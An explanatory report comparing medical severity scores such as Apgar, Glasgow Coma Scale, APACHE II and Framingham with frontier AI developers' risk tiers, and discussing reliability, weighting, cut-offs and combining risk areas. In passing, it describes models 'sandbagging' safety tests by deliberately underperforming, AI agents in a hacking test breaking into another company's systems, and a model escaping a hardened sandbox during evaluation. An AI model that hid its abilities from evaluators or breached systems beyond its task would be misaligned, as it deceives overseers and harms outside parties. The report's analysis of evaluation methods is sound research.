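# What medical severity scores teach about standardized risk scores for frontier AI models

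## How clinical severity scores and AI risk tiers work

A severity score is a number or grade for how serious a patient's condition is. A doctor or nurse works it out from a few observations, called items, such as heart rate or whether the patient's eyes open when someone speaks. Hospitals have used such scores since the 1950s, in delivery rooms, emergency departments and intensive care units.

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, now do something similar. They test a new model for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into industrial control systems. Then they place the model in a risk tier, a category with safeguards set in advance. Each company writes its own tiers, and some researchers want a single scale for all of them.

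This report compares medical scores with AI risk tiers because medicine has had seventy years to find out what goes wrong with scores, while the oldest AI tiers date from September 2023. No published work appears to make this comparison at length, so the evidence comes from separate literatures on clinical medicine and AI safety. The two fit together unevenly because doctors can check a score against what happened to large numbers of patients, who recover or die within days, while most of the disasters that AI tiers are meant to prevent have never happened.

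### Scoring one newborn

Virginia Apgar, an anesthesiologist in New York, published the best-known severity score in 1953. One minute after birth, someone in the room scores the newborn 0, 1 or 2 on each of five signs.

| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Absent | Below 100 beats a minute | 100 or more |
| Breathing | Absent | Slow or irregular, weak cry | Regular, strong cry |
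| Muscle tone | Limp | Some bending of arms and legs | Active movement |
| Response to a stimulus | None | Grimace | Cry, cough, sneeze or pulling away |
| Color | Blue or pale all over | Body pink, hands and feet blue | Pink all over |

A newborn's heart beats 110 times a minute (2 points). She breathes irregularly (1), bends her arms a little (1) and grimaces when a nurse clears her nose (1). Her body is pink, but her hands and feet are blue (1). Her Apgar score is 6. Four minutes later she is crying and kicking, her hands and feet are still blue, and she scores 9. By convention, staff regard a score of 7 or more as reassuring. While the score stays below 7, they repeat it every five minutes until twenty minutes after birth. The 7 is a cut-off, meaning a value at which the label or the action changes.

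The procedure takes seconds and needs almost no equipment. All five signs carry the same weight, although a missing heartbeat is much more serious than blue feet, and two babies with different problems can both score 6. But anyone who knows the five numbers will get the same total. Apgar wanted the score for comparing groups of babies, to see how different kinds of delivery, pain relief and resuscitation affected them. She did not design it to tell staff when to start resuscitating, and they do not wait for the one-minute score before helping a baby who isn't breathing.

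### Scores for coma and intensive care

Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett, neurosurgeons in Glasgow, published the Glasgow Coma Scale in 1974. It scores eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, so a fully alert patient scores 15 and a patient who responds to nothing scores 3. Someone who opens her eyes only when spoken to (3), talks confusedly (4) and obeys commands (6) scores 13. Teasdale and Jennett wanted to replace vague words like "stuporous" with a description that any nurse could repeat every hour, so that staff would notice a change. They reported the three responses separately at first, and the habit of adding them into one number came later.

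APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) is a more complex score, which William Knaus and his colleagues published in 1985 for intensive care. It assigns points for the worst values of twelve measurements, including temperature, blood pressure and blood sodium, during a patient's first 24 hours in the unit, then adds points for age and chronic illness, for a total between 0 and 71. One of the twelve measurements is itself a score, the Glasgow Coma Scale. An equation combines the total with the reason for admission to estimate the patient's probability of dying in the hospital. Knaus's group designed APACHE II to classify groups of patients by how sick they were, so that researchers could compare treatments and units fairly.

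A European expert meeting produced the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) in 1994, and Jean-Louis Vincent and colleagues published it in 1996. It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a maximum of 24. Doctors repeat the scoring daily. Its developers wanted to describe how organ failure develops over a patient's stay and said explicitly that they did not aim to predict death.

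### Five jobs a score can do

People put these numbers to five rather different uses.

- Describing a case. A paramedic who phones ahead with "Glasgow 7" has told the hospital a great deal in two words.
- Predicting an outcome. APACHE II and its equation give a probability of death.
- Triggering an action. Many emergency teams consider a breathing tube once the Glasgow total falls to 8.
- Comparing institutions. An auditor can add up the deaths that APACHE II predicted for a hospital's patients and set them against the deaths that occurred.
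- Rationing something scarce. During the Covid-19 pandemic several American states had plans that ranked patients for ventilators partly by SOFA.

A score can work well for one of these uses and badly for another. For description, it is mostly enough that two people assessing the same patient record the same score. A score used as a trigger needs a sensible cut-off, and the action it triggers must help the patients who cross that cut-off, which even an accurate score can't guarantee. Comparing hospitals works only if staff everywhere score alike, even when they know the results will be published. Rationing is the most demanding of the five uses because a small error in the score can decide who gets the machine.

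A score's intended use is the decision or description its developers built and tested it for. SOFA was meant for description, but its appearance in ventilator plans shows that people may use an easily computed score for purposes far from the intended one.

### Placing one AI model

For AI, the corresponding document is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies had one by the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of these frameworks included capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

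GPT-6 Astra is a good example of the process because it was the first model that OpenAI put at its highest level. OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how some ability could lead to a particular harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks an area only if the ability is measurable and the harm is plausible, severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Severe means that thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Three areas currently meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, one worry is that a lone attacker could use a model to hack military or industrial systems.

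OpenAI derives two capability thresholds, High and Critical, from the threat model. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

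OpenAI then runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance the result that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. Where more evidence seems necessary, it adds slower evaluations by human experts. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability in a test. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, gives it the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what a determined user might get out of it. It also studies "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. Delivery-room scoring doesn't have this problem, because a newborn can't hold back on purpose.

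OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning test material might have leaked into the model's training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on these, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control on a hardened operating system.

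OpenAI's tiers differ most from Apgar scores in how test results become a tier. An internal committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI calls this a holistic judgment on all the available evidence. No published rule converts test results into a tier such as "Critical" the way ratings of five signs add up to an Apgar score, so an outsider with the same results could argue about the tier but not recompute it.

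The last step is to apply safeguards, which High models need before release and Critical models need during development as well. OpenAI's written guideline for a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI only partly halted work on Astra. On August 7, 2026, it concluded that the model might be Critical and then required monitoring whenever anyone ran it with tools. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It announced the Critical rating on September 1 and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model two days later. By then, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into helping hackers, up from 59% for its predecessor, and only a small group of testers could use its most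 advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI can therefore release a model it rates Critical, but it has more to show before it may do so.

### Different ladders

Other developers follow much the same steps but arrive at different scales. In early December 2026, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, still appeared to be current, though OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop it further. OpenAI also has a second scale in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still based its assessment on the framework's two kinds of level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible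 Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a web page updated on December 2.

| Framework | Levels | Areas with levels | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High, Critical | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release (High) or already during development (Critical) |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
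| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | An assessment of remaining risk, with a written safety case at Critical levels |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Four separate thresholds, in no overall order | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | A company plan for each threshold, beside a stricter recommendation for the whole industry |

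The number of levels is the most visible difference but probably the least important. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions. Microsoft had four levels in METR's survey, from low to critical. Anthropic started with "AI Safety Levels" and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now uses those levels only for protections it already has. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe.

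Differences in meaning are harder to see because the companies share a vocabulary. Google's Critical Capability Levels mark the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. In the version that METR surveyed, the level for weapons of mass destruction concerned uplift to people with low to medium resources. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. This level is close to what OpenAI calls "High", which means meaningful help for someone with basic technical training in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI keeps "Critical" for a model that enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help. "Critical" in Google's reports therefore marks a danger about one level lower than it does in OpenAI's.

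Risk labels do not correspond exactly even between OpenAI's own documents. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons in the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators has nearly the same wording as High in its older framework. But the framework for regulators defines the harm it covers as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, while the older one defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

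Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons differently again. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a type of specialist of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred, to make a weapon with consequences on the scale of Covid-19 or worse. This criterion is clear, but it doesn't correspond to a level on any other developer's scale.

Developers differ in what triggers a risk label. Google first uses an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. If Google then finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a risk threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that the model had crossed it. An AI tier may therefore be high because the model is dangerous or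 because the evidence is limited, and readers can't tell which from the label alone. By contrast, clinical researchers who compute SOFA scores from hospital records commonly count a missing laboratory value as normal.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research departs furthest from the clinical pattern. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly come from automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold, and the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

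In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a model and the other the direction of a company's research. An Apgar score always describes a particular baby, but an AI tier can describe either of these, so it helps to check what the developer has scored.

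The tiers are mainly used for one of the five jobs, triggering actions. They also serve as rough descriptions. Prediction is only implied, since OpenAI's High and Critical definitions describe what a model can do without giving a probability of disaster. Comparing companies by tier is hardly possible while each has its own scale. The EU's Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, adds to the difficulty because it asks developers to write their own measurable tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Rationing has no close counterpart so far. OpenAI did restrict who could use Astra's hacking skills, but it did so because it feared misuse, not because supply was limited.

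Some measurements of AI ability are more general and need no threat model. Google uses general benchmarks to help decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need a full assessment. The most general measure is probably pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. Either would give every developer's model a number, but neither specifically measures ability in weapons or hacking.

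### What makes a score trustworthy

A score is reliable if the same case gets the same number whoever does the scoring. The person who assigns the score, called a rater, may be a nurse or doctor, a member of a developer's own staff, or an outside evaluator. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same case the same score, beyond what chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because two nurses who each called 90% of babies "fine" at random would still agree about 82% of the time.

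Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients by risk. If we compare a patient who died with one who survived, the one who died will nearly always have the worse score if the score discriminates well. If that happens only half the time, the score is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual death rates. Among a hundred patients with a predicted 20% chance of death, about twenty should die. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if a new treatment halves every patient's risk, the sickest patients still have the highest scores, so the ranking doesn't change, but every predicted risk is now twice the actual risk.

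That example also shows drift, a change in what a score means in practice while its written definition stays the same. Score inflation, by contrast, is a shift in recorded scores, up or down, caused by raters' incentives rather than by the cases. For example, a maternity ward that expects an audit of every Apgar score below 7 may record fewer sixes even if the newborns are no healthier.

Researchers could measure the reliability of AI tiers today by giving the same test results to several independent raters and checking whether they choose the same tier. They can't yet measure discrimination or calibration, because both require data on outcomes, and there are no records of hundreds of Critical models showing which ones led to thousands of deaths. If a model at that level causes no disaster, its tier may have been too high, or the safeguards may have worked. Doctors have a similar problem,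 since they treat the patients whose deaths they try to predict, but they have enough patients to make progress on it.

Part of the claim behind a tier can still be checked directly. OpenAI, for example, observed Astra finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. Checking how much that ability adds to the chance of a catastrophe would require data on outcomes.

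## Theory: why a few added-up items work, and what the adding loses

Virginia Apgar gave all five of her signs the same weight. A statistician would normally use cases with known outcomes to find the weights that predict best. Fitting the weights this way often improves predictions surprisingly little. Psychologists worked out why, and their explanation depends on conditions that AI risk tiers only partly meet.

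### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas were generally more accurate. In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons from psychology and medicine and found a more modest advantage, with the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly better in a third to almost half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly worse in 6% to 16%.

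Meehl was writing about formulas with fitted weights. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied formulas whose weights aren't fitted. A linear model multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called the model "proper" if its weights are the ones that best fit known outcomes, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition, a random number generator or a decision to count every item equally. He first put all the items on a common scale, because otherwise an admission test scored in the hundreds would dominate the total over a grade average between 3 and 4.

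The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in five studies, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| What the researchers predicted | Average human judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, with judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, with judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
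| Faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. Fitted weights beat equal weights only among the 861 patients, by far the largest group. Some of the numbers are uncertain (the 0.19 for an admissions committee comes from just 23 students). Only 5 of the 29 psychologists who judged the patients did better than equal weights, so averaging did not hide a group of excellent judges.

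Dawes thought people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they find. In one of his examples, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features, and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when combined in a regression.

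That is uncomfortable for AI developers, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses judgment for the step at which the doctors failed. But the studies gave judges and formulas the same items, for a kind of case that recurred often. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra included surprises, such as the suspected contamination of a test, that a fixed list of items could easily have missed. The research therefore supports using a simple formula alongside the committee more than it supports replacing the committee with one.

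### Why the weights hardly matter

Suppose two doctors score patients on the same two uncorrelated items. One doctor counts the first item double and the other counts the second double, yet their scores correlate at 0.80. If the items correlate at 0.5, as signs of the same illness often might, the scores correlate at 0.93. (The formula is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r), where r is the correlation between the items.) Many different sets of weights therefore put patients in much the same order, and equal weights are rarely far from the best ones.

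Adding also cancels out some of the noise in individual items. If four items each correlate at only 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at 0.47. If the four items were exact copies of each other, the sum would stay at 0.3. Similarly, four hacking benchmarks on which the same models always do well predict little better than one of them alone.

When a regression is run on a small sample, the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes put the point at which fitting becomes worthwhile at 15 to 20 cases per item, so a ten-item score would need 150 to 200 cases with known outcomes. No such cases exist for catastrophes caused by frontier AI models, so anyone who wants a formula for AI risk has little choice but to start with equal weights or weights from expert opinion.

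The result holds only if the items are on comparable scales and more of each item means more of the outcome, whatever the values of the other items. The items also shouldn't be negatively correlated. If the correlation between the two items were −0.5, our two doctors' scores would correlate at only 0.5, and the choice of weights would matter a great deal.

The finding still holds within those limits. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, had language models propose yes-or-no rules, used patient data to decide which to keep, and gave one point for each rule a patient met. On eight clinical prediction tasks, these checklists ranked patients about as well as more flexible interpretable models. One checklist for deaths from cystic fibrosis gives a point if lung function is at or below 50% of the expected value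 and another if it is at or below 30%. All the rules have equal weight, but a patient at or below 30% meets both of these and gets two points.

### From a regression to points

When researchers have enough outcomes to fit weights, they usually convert the weights into whole numbers that a doctor can add up. The standard method comes from Lisa Sullivan, Joseph Massaro and Ralph D'Agostino, who worked on the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease. As Sullivan (2004) explains in *Lessons Learned From Cardiovascular Risk Models*, they fit a regression, divide each measurement into bands, and give one band 0 points as a reference. They then choose how much risk one point represents, divide every other band's effect by that amount, and round.

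Suppose a logistic regression finds coefficients of 0.7, 1.3 and 0.4 for three yes-or-no risk factors, which means that the factors multiply the odds of a bad outcome by about 2.0, 3.7 and 1.5. Dividing all three coefficients by the smallest gives 1.75, 3.25 and 1, which round to 2, 3 and 1 points. Developers choose the divisor. *Development and Internal Validation of a Bailout Risk Score in PCI*, a paper on a score for a heart procedure, uses the smallest coefficient, while the Framingham score uses the effect of being five years older.

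The rounding gives some patients the same score even though their odds differ. A patient with the first and third factors gets 3 points, and so does a patient with only the second. In the regression, the first patient's odds are 3.0 times the baseline and the second's are 3.7 times.

In Sullivan's example, a 65-year-old man who doesn't smoke gets 11 points for his age, 1 for his cholesterol and 1 for his blood pressure. His total of 13 means a 12% risk of a heart attack or death from coronary disease within ten years. American guidelines at the time recommended stronger treatment above 10% and again above 20%, and the points mostly put people in the same group as the full equation did. The agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when a whole country uses the score, even this much disagreement can affect many patients. UCSF's *Simplified heart risk guideline may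 miscalculate risk millions* (2010) reported on research into how often the two versions put patients in different risk groups, which could change their treatment.

An AI developer can't follow this method, because the regression in the first step needs outcome data. It could still publish a score that gives 3 points for one test and 1 for another. Those points would look like Framingham points but would only reflect someone's opinion of how much each test matters, so readers would need to know where the weights came from.

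### The cost of a cut-off

Dividing a measurement into bands loses information too. On the Framingham sheet, an untreated man whose upper blood pressure reading is 129 gets no points, while untreated men with readings of 130 and 159 both get one.

The loss is greatest with only two bands. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, explain that cutting a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution at its median loses about as much statistical power as throwing away a third of the data. They tried such cuts on data from 207 patients with a chronic liver disease, 105 of whom died. A model using age and bilirubin (a waste product that a failing liver cannot clear) explained 61% of the variation in survival when both measurements were continuous, and 47% when both were cut at the median. The proportion of patient pairs that the model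 ranked correctly fell less, from 81% to 78%. Cutting may therefore do fairly little harm when the aim is to rank patients, and more when it is to estimate how much their risks differ.

Researchers sometimes look for the "optimal" cut-off by trying every possible value. In the liver data, the best cut-off for age was 45 when the researchers considered age alone, but 65 when they adjusted for other factors, with 52 nearly as good. They then randomly split the patients into two halves fifty times. In 41 of those splits, the best cut-off was about 52 in one half and about 65 in the other, so a 60-year-old would have counted as old in one half and young in the other. Searching this way also raises the chance of a false finding from the usual 5% to between 25% and 50%.

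Royston and colleagues accept that doctors need categories to make decisions. They recommend keeping each measurement continuous, computing the overall index, and dividing only the index into categories. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, add that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups. Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, called categorizing measurements "widely discredited" but still frequent.

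OpenAI avoids one of these mistakes by setting the cut-off for each automated test in advance, so nobody can later pick one that makes a particular model look safe. But giving every test its own pass mark turns each result into a pass or fail before the results are combined, which is the wrong order. A model that falls just short on five tests may be more dangerous than one that just passes a single test, yet a list of passes and fails would make it look safer. Publishing the raw results alongside the tier would solve most of this with little extra work.

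A more basic difficulty is that Dawes measured success by correlation, which mainly reflects whether a formula puts cases in the right order. He defended this by noting that most social choices are comparative. A university, for example, wants the best applicants it can get, not applicants above some absolute standard. But a decision to release an AI model isn't comparative. A score could rank ten models perfectly and still have a cut-off that allows their release when all ten are too dangerous.

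### Same total, different patients

The three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale can combine in 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 ways, but there are only 13 possible totals. Eighteen of the combinations add up to 9.

A patient with a total of 4 on the Glasgow Coma Scale has one point above the minimum. In *Improving the Glasgow Coma Scale score*, Healey, Osler and colleagues (2003) used records of 204,181 injured patients to compare survival by where that point came from. Among patients with this same total, 81% survived if the point came from eye opening, 73% if it came from speech, and 52% if it came from movement. Healey and colleagues also found that the movement grade alone ranked patients almost as well as the total did, and proposed using it instead in models that predict outcomes.

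Reith, Lingsma and colleagues (2017), in *Differential effects of the Glasgow Coma Scale Score and its Components*, studied 54,069 patients with head injuries and reached a different conclusion. Movement accounts for most of the score's predictive power in the worst cases, with totals from 3 to 7. But among patients with a total of 14, 73% had lost their one point for speech, usually because they were confused, and a score for movement alone would have missed them. Patients with the same total but different combinations of item scores had different death rates at every total from 4 to 14 except 6 and 7.

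These differences can matter a lot to a particular patient, but accounting for them barely improves prediction on average. In the three databases that Reith and colleagues combined, the separate grades explained 21.1%, 21.6% and 26.8% of the variation in deaths, by one common measure, compared with 20.2%, 20.5% and 26.3% for the total. Some of the unusual combinations are rare, and others are probably typing errors. The case for keeping the grades separate is therefore much stronger for a doctor treating one person than for a researcher comparing large groups. AI developers are nearly always in the doctor's position, because they decide about one model at a time.

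An Apgar total can also hide how much help a baby is getting. Under one version of the scoring rules, a premature baby who is pink only because of extra oxygen gets the same 2 points for color as a baby who needs no help. Rüdiger, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*, therefore gave 1,855 premature babies two scores, one for their condition and one for the treatments they had needed. Taken five minutes after birth, the two scores together predicted death better than either did alone. The treatment score alone predicted serious illness among the survivors slightly better than the two scores together. For everyday use, the researchers recommended recording both scores side by side.

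AI models present the same problem. A model may do little harm because it is weak, or because it is powerful but has strong safeguards. Astra is very good at hacking, but in OpenAI's tests it also refused most requests to help hackers. A single score combining capability and safeguards could rate Astra the same as a much weaker model with no safeguards, even though Astra could do much more harm if someone found a way around its refusals.

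### Adding up risk areas

A shared AI scale would also need a rule for combining areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It could add the scores, as SOFA does with six organ systems, or take the highest one. Suppose we use OpenAI's levels and its three areas, and give a model 1 point for each area in which it is High and 2 for each in which it is Critical. Model A is Critical in cybersecurity and below High elsewhere, for a total of 2. Model B is High in all three areas, for a total of 3. Model B is rated more dangerous if we add the scores, but Model A is if we take the highest one.

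The right answer depends on how much riskier each level is than the one below it. Suppose a High rating means a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in that area and a Critical rating means 1 in 100. Probabilities this small can be added across areas, so A's risk is about 1% and B's is 0.03%. Adding the points would rank B as riskier even though A is about 30 times as risky, while taking the highest area would rank them correctly. But if Critical were only twice as risky as High, A's risk would be 2 in 10,000 and B's would be 3 in 10,000, and adding the points would give the right order. Nobody has measured the gap between the levels. The official definitions suggest it is large, which favors using the highest area.

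If the overall rating is the highest rating in any area, it is more likely to be too high when there are more areas, because one mistake is enough to raise it. Suppose evaluators wrongly give a harmless model a high rating 5% of the time in each area, and their errors are independent. The overall rating will then be too high 14% of the time with three areas and 40% of the time with ten.

Adding can also fail within a single area. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to complete several steps, and a model that helps greatly with one step but not with the others may not help much overall. A sum can still work well when features combine by multiplication. For Dawes's ellipses, the experimenters computed each value by multiplying three features in pairs and adding the products, yet a plain sum of the features correlated with the true values at 0.97. But a sum can fail badly when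 one feature is high and the others are low. Features of 3, 3 and 3 would give a true value of 27, and features of 9, 0 and 0 would give zero, but both sets add up to 9.

There is a good argument against combining risk areas into one score for triggering safeguards. A developer needs to know which area is the problem, because monitoring for hackers does nothing to stop someone who wants help with a biological virus. A combined score might still be useful for telling the public roughly how worried to be.

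### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A different approach is to measure a model's general capability. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The index deals with the problem that most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that each model has one number for its capability, and that each benchmark has one number for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how sharply scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve connects the three. In its usual form it is

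expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. With an invented slope of 2, a model 0.6 units more capable would score 77%. On Ho and colleagues' scale, 0.6 units is about one year of progress at the frontier.

Researchers in education call this method item response theory and use it to compare students who sat different exams. It works as long as the exams overlap. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results allow A and C to be compared. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the curves match the recorded scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. In simulated data, their method could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months.

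This index avoids some of the problems with tiers. Every developer's models are on the same scale, there are no cut-offs, and no committee has to choose the weights. But the weights come from how benchmark scores vary with one another, whereas Framingham's come from how risk factors vary with heart attacks. No information about harm goes into the index. Two models with the same index may differ widely in their ability to hack, just as two patients with a Glasgow total of 4 may differ in their chance of survival. The index also stays the same if a developer adds or removes a model's safeguards. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing a model by a single number is a simplification, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks.

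General ability may still predict danger well, just as age predicts death. Age accounted for 11 of the 13 points in Sullivan's example. A doctor who knew only a patient's age could make a decent guess at his risk, but wouldn't know whether to treat his cholesterol or his blood pressure. Similarly, a high index is a good reason to test a model for specific dangers, but it shouldn't replace those tests. The same limit applies to pretraining loss.

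### Which way the items point

Dawes summed up the skill that prediction requires as "to know what variables to look at and then know how to add". The difficult part for AI developers is knowing what variables to look at. All five of his studies had an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a grade, that could confirm that the items were scored in the right direction, and AI developers don't have one.

He did argue that equal weights are useful even when nobody can measure the outcome. His best example is a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers told two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, that they cared about stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury, and not harming bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each point. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers counted all three equally and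 found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping people and less likely to injure them. The city council accepted it. A panel could score AI models in much the same way, with the public's representatives choosing which harms count and technical experts rating each model.

In Denver, however, everyone knew which direction was good for each of the three items. With AI this is sometimes unclear. A low score on a hacking test normally means less danger, but it may mean more if the model is deliberately holding back. Clinical scores also contain items that change direction. Very high and very low temperatures are both bad signs, for example, so APACHE II gives points for both. But a hacking score of 20% could come from a weak model or from one pretending to be weak, and no table of points can separate the two cases without other evidence.

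One of Dawes's methods needs no outcome data. Researchers can fit a formula to an expert's past judgments, and the formula usually predicts better than the expert, apparently because it applies the expert's policy consistently. OpenAI's committee has rated too few models for this, but it could rate a few hundred invented sets of test results, and researchers could fit a formula to those ratings. The formula would make the committee's ratings more consistent, but if the committee were wrong about what a low hacking score means, the formula would repeat the error every time.

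Developers can check some of the directions now by seeing whether models that score higher on a quick automated biology test also help novices more in a supervised laboratory task. That would connect the test to uplift, though not to actual attacks.

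## Historical and survey evidence: how simple scores came into general use

A score can have well-chosen items and still go unused. Wyatt and Altman noted in *Prognostic models* (1995) that researchers were publishing hundreds of models for predicting patients' outcomes every year, but doctors routinely relied on very few of them for difficult decisions. The two exceptions they named were the Glasgow Coma Scale and APACHE III, a later version of APACHE II.

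### Why doctors ignore most scores

Wyatt and Altman thought that doctors ignore a model if they find it hard to believe or awkward to use. Doctors need to be able to collect the data in time for the decision, do the arithmetic easily and see how the model produces its answer. Arbitrary cut-offs make a model less believable, since a skin cancer 4 mm thick is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one of 3.9 mm.

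Wyatt and Altman wanted developers to show that a model's predictions were accurate, that they held up in other places and later years, and, through a controlled trial, that giving them to doctors improved care. Only a handful of models had adequate evidence on all of this, so doctors may have ignored the models out of healthy skepticism. Wyatt and Altman suspected that some developers had only wanted a publication, because their models predicted events of no clinical interest or gave an answer too late to use.

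This was the informed opinion of two specialists, not a survey of doctors. Their point about convenience fits the scores that did spread, but their point about evidence does not fit them well, because doctors took up the Apgar score and the Glasgow Coma Scale without waiting for a controlled trial of either.

### The Apgar score

In American delivery rooms around 1950, no one was assigned to look at the newborn. The obstetrician still had to deliver the placenta, the anesthesiologist was attending to the mother, and the pediatrician was often somewhere else, as Jackson (2025) describes in *The Apgar score and race*. Infant mortality in the United States had improved since 1930, but death rates in the first 24 hours had hardly changed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Obstetric Anesthesia and a Scorecard for Newborns, 1949-1958*.

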